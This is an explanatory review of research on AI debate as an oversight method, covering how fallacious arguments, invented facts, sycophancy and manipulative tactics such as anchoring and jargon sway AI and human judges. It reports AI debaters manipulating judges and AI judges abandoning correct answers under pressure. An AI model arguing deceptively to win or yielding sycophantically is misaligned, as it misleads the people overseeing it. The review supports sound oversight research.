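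Differences in ability can't explain this, because it also happened when models debated copies of themselves. Their average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt gave that chance as exactly 50%, the average estimate started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%.

The debates had no correct answers, and the AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check whether losing debaters were more overconfident than winning ones. The debaters' confidence estimates may also be partly role-play, since the models were told to win. Either way, a debater's stated confidence would be a poor guide to whether its side is right. Asking models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise in average confidence to about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, which is still well above 50%.

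## Are AI judges swayed by fallacious arguments?

Fallacious arguments can persuade AI models to abandon correct answers. In the largest test, six models from 2023 and 2024 abandoned between 11% and 38% of their correct answers after reading up to three fallacious arguments. The fallacies may not have been the cause, because the arguments also contained invented facts. The best recent models were fairly hard to sway in a test on legal disputes, but their verdicts still depended partly on who argued each side.

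### Fallacies on disputed topics

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* In their benchmark, LOGICOM, one model tries to persuade another to accept a claim. The persuader was always GPT-3.5, and the listener was either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The 200 claims came in opposite pairs, such as that declawing a cat should be illegal and that it should be legal. Conversations lasted up to ten rounds, and a third model, PaLM, usually decided whether the listener had agreed.

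Each claim was tested three times under each of three conditions. In one, the persuader wrote its own arguments without help. In the other two, a helper model rewrote the persuader's arguments, either to include fallacies or to be persuasive but fair. The fair rewrites checked whether any kind of help would make the persuader more successful.

| Listener | Agreed, no helper | Agreed, fair helper | Agreed, fallacious helper |
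|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | about 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 37% | about 40% | 67% |

The middle column is calculated from how often one helper succeeded where the other failed. With GPT-3.5 as the listener, the fallacious helper alone succeeded on 17.7% of claims and the fair helper alone on 10.5%, so the fair helper's overall success rate must be about seven points below the fallacious helper's 37%.

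Payandeh and colleagues report that, relative to a persuader without a helper, fallacies convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often. But the rates in their table give increases of 28% and 81% over that baseline. Using the fair helper as the baseline gives 24% and 68%, which is close to the reported figure for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5. The raw differences are safer to rely on. Compared with no helper, fallacies added eight percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 30 for GPT-4.

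GPT-4 contradicted itself by accepting both sides of at least a third of the topics. The claims came in opposite pairs, so a consistent listener could accept at most half of them, but GPT-4 accepted 67%. Changing its mind wasn't an error in itself, because the topics had no right answer.

Many of these agreements may not have been changes of mind. Across the three conditions, GPT-4 ended up agreeing in about 48% of conversations, but it switched to agreeing in only 20% of those it began by disagreeing. More than half of its agreements must therefore have come in conversations where it agreed within the first two rounds. It may have already held that view, or the first argument may have persuaded it immediately. The fallacious helper's permitted fallacies also included "False information", so it could win by making things up.

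### Fallacies against known facts

Shen and colleagues avoided the problem of disputed topics by using 1,952 factual questions, such as the one about Earth's crust. Their benchmark, LoFa, tests each model as follows:

1. The researchers ask the question, and continue only if the model answers correctly.
2. They assert a false answer without any argument, and continue only if the model doesn't accept it.
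3. They give a fallacious argument for the false answer and ask the question again. They do this up to three times with the same type of fallacy, stopping if the model gives a wrong answer.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the arguments from a mix of Wikipedia facts and ones it had invented. It also checked that each argument contained the intended fallacy, and in a trial its labels agreed with those of five human experts more than 95% of the time.

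The score is called LFR@k, for logical fallacy resistance after *k* arguments:

LFR@k = |V ∩ (Cₖ ∪ Uₖ)| / |V|

V is the set of questions that pass the first two steps, Cₖ is the set the model still answers correctly after *k* arguments, and Uₖ is the set on which it says it is unsure.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, then accepts the bare false claim on ten of them, which leaves 80 in V. If it gets eight of these wrong after the first argument, LFR@1 is 72/80, or 90%. If it gets another 12 wrong after each of the next two arguments, LFR@2 is 75% and LFR@3 is 60%. But if 12 of the 48 remaining answers are "Don't know", the model has kept the right answer on only 36 of 80 questions, or 45%. LFR@k counts "Don't know" as resistance, so it is more lenient than a count of correct answers kept. When asked whether people learn faster in their preferred learning style, GPT-3.5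 was counted as resisting twice because it answered "Don't know", then gave in after the third argument.

The next table shows LFR@3 as a percentage, averaged over LoFa's four sets of questions. The averages are recalculated from the scores for each set because several published averages don't match those scores. The three Llama models are different sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Fallacy | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
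|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 26 | 20 | 29 | 56 | 80 | 87 |
| Straw man | 44 | 45 | 57 | 59 | 78 | 85 |
| Appeal to authority | 59 | 72 | 80 | 40 | 67 | 80 |
| False dilemma | 57 | 69 | 74 | 68 | 84 | 91 |
| False cause | 68 | 78 | 86 | 67 | 89 | 93 |
| Hasty generalization | 66 | 79 | 85 | 76 | 88 | 94 |
| Red herring | 69 | 82 | 89 | 75 | 91 | 95 |
| Ad hominem | 78 | 87 | 90 | 74 | 86 | 89 |
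| Slippery slope | 75 | 87 | 88 | 73 | 91 | 88 |
| Circular reasoning | 77 | 83 | 93 | 70 | 89 | 93 |
| **All ten** | **62** | **70** | **77** | **66** | **84** | **89** |

The Llama models were most vulnerable to equivocation, followed by straw men, while the two GPT models were most vulnerable to appeals to authority. GPT-4 scored 39.2% against such appeals on one set of questions and between 71% and 79% on the other three.

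Shen and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to fallacies that distract or distort than to errors of reasoning or evidence. They count red herrings and ad hominem arguments as distractions, but most models resisted these about as well as they resisted circular reasoning. The greater vulnerability comes from equivocation, straw men and appeals to authority.

One conversation suggests that equivocation may be effective because it lets a model agree without denying any fact it has learned. Llama 70B correctly said that Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup. The persuader argued that Brazil had hosted it "spiritually" through its fans, then through the players it supplied, and finally through a Brazilian network's streaming rights. Llama identified the trick, calling the persuader "a master of semantic pivots", but conceded that Brazil was a host in some sense and then chose Brazil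 as its answer.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger Llama models resisted fallacious arguments better on average, with scores rising from 62% to 70% to 77%. But the 70B model did worse than the 8B model against equivocation on three of the four sets of questions, and even the largest model kept only 29% of its answers when faced with it.

Shen and colleagues also told GPT-4 to think step by step on the set of questions where it had done worst. Its scores against most fallacies rose by about 7 to 13 points, with the largest gain against straw men, but its score against appeals to authority fell by 1.9 points. The prompt also told GPT-4 not to add any explanation to its answer, so it may have had little chance to reason before choosing.

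They suspect that training on human feedback makes GPT models defer to authority, because it rewards them for using what a user tells them. They didn't test this. The explanation would fit the finding in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that models give authority more weight than people do.

The researchers examined which words Llama 8B's internal layers favoured in two cases where a fallacious argument swayed the model. The later layers first favoured words such as "None", then the false answer. In a third case, where the model was not swayed, these words appeared more weakly and the model chose the correct answer. Three examples are too few to show that this pattern explains the failures.

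### Fallacies or invented facts?

LoFa's second step shows that a model can withstand a bare false claim. The third step adds a fallacy, but it also adds invented evidence, more text and repetition. One argument includes an invented report that NASA scientists compared Earth's crust with those of the Moon and Mars and found it rich in silicon, with oxygen "merely a supporting actor". A judge that believed this report would have some reason to change its answer, and its mistake would be believing the report.

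To separate these causes, researchers would need arguments that use the same invented facts without a fallacy, and fallacious arguments that use only true facts. LoFa has no such matched arguments. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of rhetoric. It found that persuasive language influenced AI graders of mathematics solutions, although such language does not affect whether a solution is correct.

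A further experiment suggests that the type of fallacy explains only part of LoFa's results. When GPT-4 rather than DeepSeek-R1 produced the arguments and their invented facts, the average scores of all three models tested rose by 3 to 12 points. On one set, GPT-4's score against appeals to authority rose from 39.2% to 74.5%. The arguments were still labelled appeals to authority, so GPT-4's apparent deference to authority must depend heavily on how convincing the fake authorities are.

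Shen and colleagues also compared how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 construct arguments. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged more than 90% of each model's arguments logically sound on matters of opinion. When the models had to defend false answers to factual questions, the share fell to 25% for DeepSeek and 9% for GPT-4. This suggests that models argue fallaciously much more often when assigned a false position, although Gemini may have marked some arguments down because their conclusions were false. DeepSeek both argued better and resisted fallacious arguments better than GPT-4 on most questions, but two models are too few to establish a link between these abilities.

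LoFa also has no opponent to expose the fallacies. An opponent could have pointed out that "host" had changed meaning, but Llama had already noticed this and gave in anyway. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes a similar failure in full debates, where losing debaters correctly identified the flaw but the AI judge made no use of it.

### Judges who hear both sides

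A model that never changed its answer would score 100% on LoFa but be useless as a judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue that a legal judge should be "persuadable, but not unduly so". They measure how much a model's verdict depends on which advocate argues each side.

The study used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judge set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side, always written by two different models. Most of the set-ups came in pairs that used the same model with more or less reasoning.

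Each advocate was equally likely to represent either side, so a judge who ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that win *m₁* and *m₂* of *n* cases against each other, a judge's persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 90 of 120 cases and the other wins 30, p₂ is 60/240, or 0.25. This is the difference between the better advocate's 75% win rate and an even 50%.

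Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge.

A judge can score low on this measure either because it forms its own view or because it can't tell good arguments from bad, so Suttle and Lillis added two tests. In the first, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the second, they gave each judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached when given no arguments. In one version of the second test, the judge read the argument afresh. In the other, the argument came as a user's reply to the judge's earlier verdict.

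| Judge | Better advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, read afresh | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
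| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The rows for the other five models show the set-up with more reasoning. GPT-5 nano probably had difficulty comparing the arguments, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column of results. Reversing the order changed 58% of its verdicts, and one-sided arguments changed about 80%. Gemini was hard to sway on every test, which suggests it was forming its own view.

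Some verdicts change after a reversal only because of random variation. When Gemini saw no arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs on the same case would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time. The 11% of its verdicts that changed after a reversal may therefore have nothing to do with order. Order probably did affect Claude, which changed 18% of its verdicts after a reversal but gave its usual verdict 97% of the time when it saw no arguments.

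Claude was also five times as likely to abandon its verdict when the opposing argument came as a reply from a user. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. LoFa's arguments also came as replies, so some of the failures it recorded may reflect sycophancy more than an inability to recognize fallacies. However, GPT-5.1, Qwen and DeepSeek were less likely to change their verdicts when the argument came from a user. In a debate, the judge hears two opposing sides, so it has no single user to agree with.

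### What persuaded the legal judges?

The content of the arguments had some influence. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups. Most margins were small, with win rates between 51% and 68%.

Two law graduates also compared the advocates' arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest. The graduates are a weak standard of comparison, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, and chance alone would have produced about 90 agreements.

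Some judges favored the advocate who made more separate points. Qwen3-8B sided with that advocate in up to 59% of cases, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 43% to 45%. A judge like Qwen might reward a debater for piling up weak points. But the advocates also differed in other ways, so the number of points may not explain the judges' choices.

The study doesn't show whether these judges are swayed by fallacious arguments. The advocates were instructed to be honest, nobody counted the fallacies in their arguments, and the cases had no agreed right answer. A judge who sided with the better advocate may have been responding to better reasoning.

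### Persuading without evaluating well

A model can be good at persuading people and still be poor at judging persuasion. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model. Of the people who debated a version of GPT-4 Turbo that followed formal rules of dialogue, 11% said they had changed their minds.

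Five professional annotators and four models that hadn't taken part in the debates then scored the arguments and picked a winner. In 73% of cases, the annotators picked the side whose arguments they had scored higher. The models did so in only 55% of cases on average, and the two reasoning models did so least often, with 37% for o3-mini and 35% for DeepSeek R1. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, while no model called more than 4% draws.

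The models also picked the second player as the winner in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for the annotators. In the debates with people, the second player was the AI, so the models may have favoured either the second player or AI-written text.

de Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model needn't understand a debate to argue convincingly in it. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, partly because the models that evaluated the debates weren't the ones that had done the persuading. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately about who had won. And GPT-4o's agreement with them was fairly good on narrower questions, such as whether a speaker's reasons were relevant.

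*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) later compared 22 debaters, using formal rules of dialogue to decide who had won on logic and collecting separate judgements of who was more persuasive. The two rankings differed systematically. If AI judges reward persuasiveness over logic, training debaters to win could make their arguments worse.

### Do newer reasoning models resist better?

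Nobody appears to have repeated LoFa on the reasoning models of 2026. The legal study gives mixed evidence about whether reasoning helps models resist persuasion. With more reasoning, the large commercial models were slightly harder to persuade in five of six comparisons, but several smaller models were easier to persuade. Nearly all these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Greater size doesn't always help either. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models reference texts they had subtly altered to point towards wrong answers, for example by changing the date a law took effect. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material. On legal questions, larger models tended to rely more on the altered texts, perhaps because they were better at following instructions and so gave more weight to whatever the prompt contained.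 An altered law resembles LoFa's invented experts in presenting a false premise as authoritative, though it isn't itself a fallacy.

Reasoning may make a model easier to mislead when it starts out unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek with reasoning on and off, after a user had stated a false belief. With reasoning on, the models were less likely to go from a correct answer to an uncertain one. But they were more likely to go from an uncertain answer to the user's false one, which Qwen did 56% of the time and Doubao 40%. Judges in a debate will often start out unsure, but LoFa doesn't test such cases because it drops every question the model doesn't answer correctly at the start.

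## Are human judges swayed by fallacious arguments?

Fallacious arguments can probably sway human judges, especially those who don't notice the fallacy. People find an argument much less convincing when they think it contains a fallacy, but they miss many fallacies. In the most relevant test of full debates, four manipulative tactics, including fallacies, together moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Too few people judged the debates with fallacies to establish that fallacies alone have an effect.

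### Emotional language

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional language makes fallacies harder to spot. They had four language models rewrite 200 fallacious arguments from the LOGIC dataset in more emotional language, producing 800 versions. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. A model added an appeal to imagine the joy of watching ferrets play.

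Three crowd workers read each argument, labeled it with one of five fallacy types or "none", and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. They found a fallacy in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional versions. They also identified the type less accurately in the emotional versions, with an average F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.56 for the originals. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed fallacies and wrong labels. Their lowest score, 0.38, was for arguments in which the model Qwen3-32B had replaced neutral words with loaded ones.

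Some of this drop may come from the answer options. Workers also had to choose "none" if they saw a fallacy that wasn't on the list, and appeal to emotion wasn't on it. A worker who objected to the emotional language would therefore have counted as missing the fallacy.

Emotional language hardly changed how convincing the arguments seemed, raising the average rating by 0.04 standard deviations. Ratings were much more strongly linked to whether workers noticed a fallacy. They averaged 0.9 standard deviations above a worker's usual level when the worker chose "none", compared with averages from about 0.2 below to 0.1 above when the worker named a fallacy.

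This link could work in either direction. People may find an argument convincing because they miss its flaw, or they may miss the flaw because they already agree with the conclusion and don't look for one. The workers' feelings could matter too. Workers who reported fear, sadness or enjoyment all found the arguments more convincing than average, but those who reported enjoyment named the fallacies most accurately, while those who reported fear or sadness named them least accurately.

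These arguments were mostly easy to dismiss, since 59% of the ratings were the lowest possible. A debater trained to win would presumably be more persuasive than textbook examples.

### Labels that say who wrote an argument

People's judgement of an argument's logic also depends on who they think wrote it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of them fallacious. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of four labels or none. Participants also rated how much they trusted the commenter. The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

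| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

People rated the logic of fallacious comments almost a full point higher when the comments were labeled as written mainly by a human. Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. A general preference for human writing would presumably have raised those ratings too, so the label seems to have made people less critical of bad reasoning specifically. Nahar and colleagues suggest that participants who saw this label relied more on mental shortcuts, which is consistent with their finishing about three minutes sooner.

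Three language models rated the same comments, and the labels had almost no effect on their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the three at separating sound comments from fallacious ones, with a gap of 1.24 points between its ratings of the two. People who saw no label did slightly better, with a gap of about 1.4 points. But when the label said "human", the gap in people's ratings shrank to about 0.5 points, smaller than any model's.

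People were most lenient towards hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. An AI assistant might therefore catch some fallacies that a human judge would miss.

In a debate between two AI systems, both sides would be labelled as AI, so the label shouldn't favour either. It might still affect how critically judges read. If it makes them more critical, experiments in which judges think the debaters are human could overstate how easily fallacies sway judges who know that the debaters are AI systems.

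### Explanations that don't support the verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people notice when a reason doesn't support a conclusion. They had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). Each person then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline and could revise the rating. The verdicts were wrong about half the time. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, a model released in 2020.

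A wrong verdict from an AI system raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on its own, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. So the system's explanations swayed people beyond the effect of its verdicts.

Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that falsehoods are more persuasive. If people already lean towards the right answer, an honest explanation has less room to change their ratings.

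Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that they could be true without making the verdict true. In one example, the headline announced a nonexistent event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the explanation supported it by describing a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if the tour had been real, it wouldn't have shown that the event was. An irrelevant reason like this one resembles a red herring, although invalidity isn't the same as an informal fallacy.

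People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) estimated this effect at −0.35 (p = 0.02) in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the paper. The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could protect them from deception.

The evidence for this is weak. For true headlines, the estimate was −0.31 (p = 0.13), which could be due to chance. Even if the effect were real, it would contradict the claim, because these explanations argued that true headlines were false, so a drop in belief would mean that the invalid ones deceived people slightly more. For false headlines, the comparison probably depends on only about seven invalid explanations, since the study used 28 headlines in total, each with one deceptive explanation. A few unusually implausible headlines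 could have produced the whole effect.

More persuasive wording doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people AI predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Accuracy hardly changed with any style of explanation.

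### Debates about detective stories

In all these experiments, people read arguments or explanations without hearing from an opponent. Liu and colleagues instead tested manipulative tactics in full debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a necklace disappeared from a bedroom during a party. The thief wore high heels that dented the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a retired colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets.

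Each debater spoke three times, first recounting facts that suited its side, then making its accusation, and finally rebutting the opposing accusation. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but were instructed not to invent any. This avoids a problem with LoFa, the test of AI judges in which the fallacious arguments also contained made-up facts. The human judges read only the debate, not the story.

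The researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones for each story, for a total of 68. In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four tactics. The right side and the wrong side used each tactic equally often, so the researchers could separate the tactic's effect from the effect of being right. The analysis covers 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for identifying the real culprit. The table shows how far each tactic shifted verdicts towards the side that used it.

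| Tactic | What the manipulated side did | Judges | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacies | Used one of seven fallacy types, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 76 | 7.1 points |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to an early fact as the standard for weighing everything else | 74 | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms | 75 | 7.2 points |
| Length | Added another reason and more supporting facts | 72 | 11.1 points |
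| **All four** | | **297** | **8.6 points** |

The overall figure, an average gain of 8.6 points for the side using a tactic, comes from comparing two groups of judges. The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the time when it used a tactic and 49.7% when its opponent did. The gain is half of this 17.2-point difference.

The first speaker won 70.8% of the ordinary debates, slightly more than when it used a tactic, so only the second speaker visibly benefited from using one. This difference may be due to chance, because only 72 people judged ordinary debates. The first speaker also had less to gain, because it already won most of the time.

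The tactics had no effect on overall accuracy, because they helped the right side as often as the wrong one. But going by the published figures, judges were right only about 51% of the time in both ordinary and manipulated debates, which is close to chance. Liu and colleagues cite other experiments in which debate did help people, so these stories may have been unusually hard to judge from a short debate.

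These results correspond to *a* of about 0.01 and *s* of about 0.09 in the earlier calculation of what a reward for winning encourages. If only the side accusing the innocent suspect used a tactic, the right side's chance of winning would fall to about 43%.

### Why the evidence on fallacies alone is weak

The overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and if the tactics had no effect, evidence this strong would arise about 0.2% of the time. The researchers registered the hypothesis before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose it to suit the results.

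The estimate for fallacies is almost as large, but its interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0 points, so the true effect could be twice the overall average, or fallacies could slightly hurt the side that uses them. The interval is wide mainly because only 76 of the 297 people who judged manipulated debates judged debates with fallacies. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 7.1 points would have required roughly 360 judges for the fallacy debates alone.

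The four estimates are close together, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the tactics differ in strength (p = 0.96). If all four work equally well, 8.6 points is the best guess for fallacies too. But they could easily have missed a 10-point difference between two tactics, so fallacies might contribute little to the overall result. Only 16 debates had fallacies, about two for each of the seven types, which is too few to compare the types.

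The length tactic has the largest estimate, but it may not be a trick. The longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason with its own facts, so judges may have preferred them for the added evidence. The overall finding doesn't depend on this tactic, since the other three average about 7.8 points, with a rough 95% interval of 1.5 to 14 points.

### Did judges notice the tactics?

Most judges couldn't identify the tactics. When asked after their verdict, 55% of judges who had read a manipulated debate reported some biased behaviour, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the tactic.

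For fallacies, these figures were 24% and 8%. The 8% may understate what people noticed, because the questionnaire never used the word "fallacy". It described the tactic as a recurring "reasoning shortcut", and a judge who had spotted a straw man might not have recognised it from that description.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not. Perhaps they noticed the tactic and discounted the argument. But some may have rejected a side for other reasons and then called it biased when asked.

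Identifying the manipulated side didn't make judges more accurate. Those who did were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't. This makes sense because the right side used the tactics as often as the wrong side, so a judge who penalised the tactics would reject true accusations as often as false ones.

### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order and argue that their balanced design rules out other explanations. But the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the design can't rule out that the first two were easier to judge.

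The next table compares the stories in three ways. The website that published them let readers vote on whether each suspect was guilty. The first percentage column shows how much of the "guilty" vote for the two suspects in the debate went to the culprit. The last column covers the 242 human judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Right side spoke | Culprit's share of readers' votes | AI judges right in the ordinary debate | Human judges right |
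|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |

The human judges did worse on the trophy and briefcase stories than on the quarterback and necklace stories, even though the first two were slightly easier by both other measures. This makes an effect of speaking order more plausible, but four stories are too few to be sure. Researchers could test it by showing each debate to different judges in both orders, as Suttle and Lillis did with AI judges of legal cases.

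Judges' accuracy also seemed to depend on the type of evidence they relied on. Those who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But this advantage came largely from the necklace story, where the dents in the carpet point to the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16, many of whom focused on the colonel's large pockets. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

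Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from manipulation either. In manipulated debates, judges who did so chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts. Only two of the eight who pointed to inconsistencies in the case chose that side, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion.

### Limits of the experiment

The tactics that people saw had already worked on AI judges. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six models changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. They regenerated each of the other debates until it passed. Unscreened fallacies might therefore have less effect on people.

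This selection is partly realistic for debate as an oversight method, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked. But a regenerated speech could pass because its argument was better in some other way, and the improvement would then look like an effect of the tactic. Another filter removed clumsy speeches by requiring an AI judge to give each side at least 27 out of 30 points for qualities including evidence and logic, so people saw the fallacies only in speeches that looked excellent.

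A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the fallacies. To keep everything else constant, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. If a debater claimed that there were only two possible explanations, its opponent never pointed out a third. The debates don't establish their conclusion that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, because the opponent could respond to the accusation but not to the fallacies.

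The case for debate depends on these responses. In the earlier calculation, *s* is the effect a trick still has after the opponent has had a chance to expose it, but the 8.6 points measure the effect of an unanswered trick. Setting *s* at 0.09 may therefore overstate the danger.

The researchers told the debaters to use these tactics, so the experiment also doesn't show how often models would use fallacies without being told to, or whether they would learn to if rewarded for winning.

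### Teaching people to spot fallacies

People can learn to recognise fallacies fairly quickly. In *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news* (Hruschka and Appel, 2023), 116 people spent 30 minutes studying a text about either informal fallacies or fake news. A week later, those who had studied fallacies were better at identifying fallacious arguments.

It is less clear that this skill helps people judge what is true. The two groups were equally good at telling real news from fake, but with no untrained group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether either lesson helped. People who were better at identifying fallacies also tended to be better at judging news, though some people may be more careful at both.

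A chatbot could give more practice than a text. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, a tutor built on a language model. It divides a student's argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them, then asks about whichever part is missing or weak. If a student says that a politician is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals, the tutor might ask for an example of the friend's behaviour affecting the politician's work.

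Ordinary models were poor at this kind of teaching. In a pilot study with simulated students, they never explicitly challenged the student's reasoning in 53% of the conversations. Twenty people who tried LFTutor rated it above ordinary models, but they were rating the quality of the teaching, not whether students later resist fallacies in a real argument.

The debate experiment gives some reason to doubt that knowledge or experience protects judges from fallacious arguments. Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate were just as likely as other judges to choose the side that used it. Experience of judging debates didn't improve accuracy, and people who said they knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% compared with 58%). Danry and colleagues found that people who claimed more knowledge of a headline's topic were slightly more likely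 to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But knowledge and experience were self-reported in all these cases, and people who overrate their expertise may differ from people with real training.

Training judges to recognise fallacies might help debate even if it doesn't make verdicts more accurate at first, because debaters would have less reason to use fallacies. This would work only if judges could also recognise false accusations of fallacy.

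### Checklists for judges

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist during the debate that asks them to assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to objections before they decide. The idea comes from research on courtroom judges, who also make intuitive errors. Liu and colleagues report that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent.

A checklist can make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. If most judges favour the first speaker, a checklist that leads them to agree more often could strengthen that bias. A general question such as "Is this argument logical?" may do little to help a judge who has already missed the fallacy.

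Walton's critical questions, such as whether a cited expert works in the relevant field, would make a more specific checklist. No one appears to have tested one in AI debates. A good test would use debate questions with known answers and let the opponent reply to the fallacies, to show whether the checklist helps judges recognise a good objection.

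## Does debate still bring judges closer to the truth?

In four experiments published since 2023, debate made people more accurate by between 7 and more than 30 percentage points. AI judges clearly improved when the debaters could quote a text that the judges couldn't see, but without such a text some improved and others got worse. These are net figures, so a judge can fall for some bad arguments and still become more accurate overall.

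Researchers compare debate with the judge's unaided answer and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer. Consultancy is easier to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time, even on questions she could have answered alone. A method that beats consultancy may therefore only mislead judges less, without making them more accurate than they would be unaided.

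### Debaters who have read a hidden text

The early experiments gave debaters an advantage over the judge by letting only the debaters read the text in question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, mostly student debaters, argued over questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with models as the debaters. The table shows how often judges were right.

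| Study | Debaters | Judges | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
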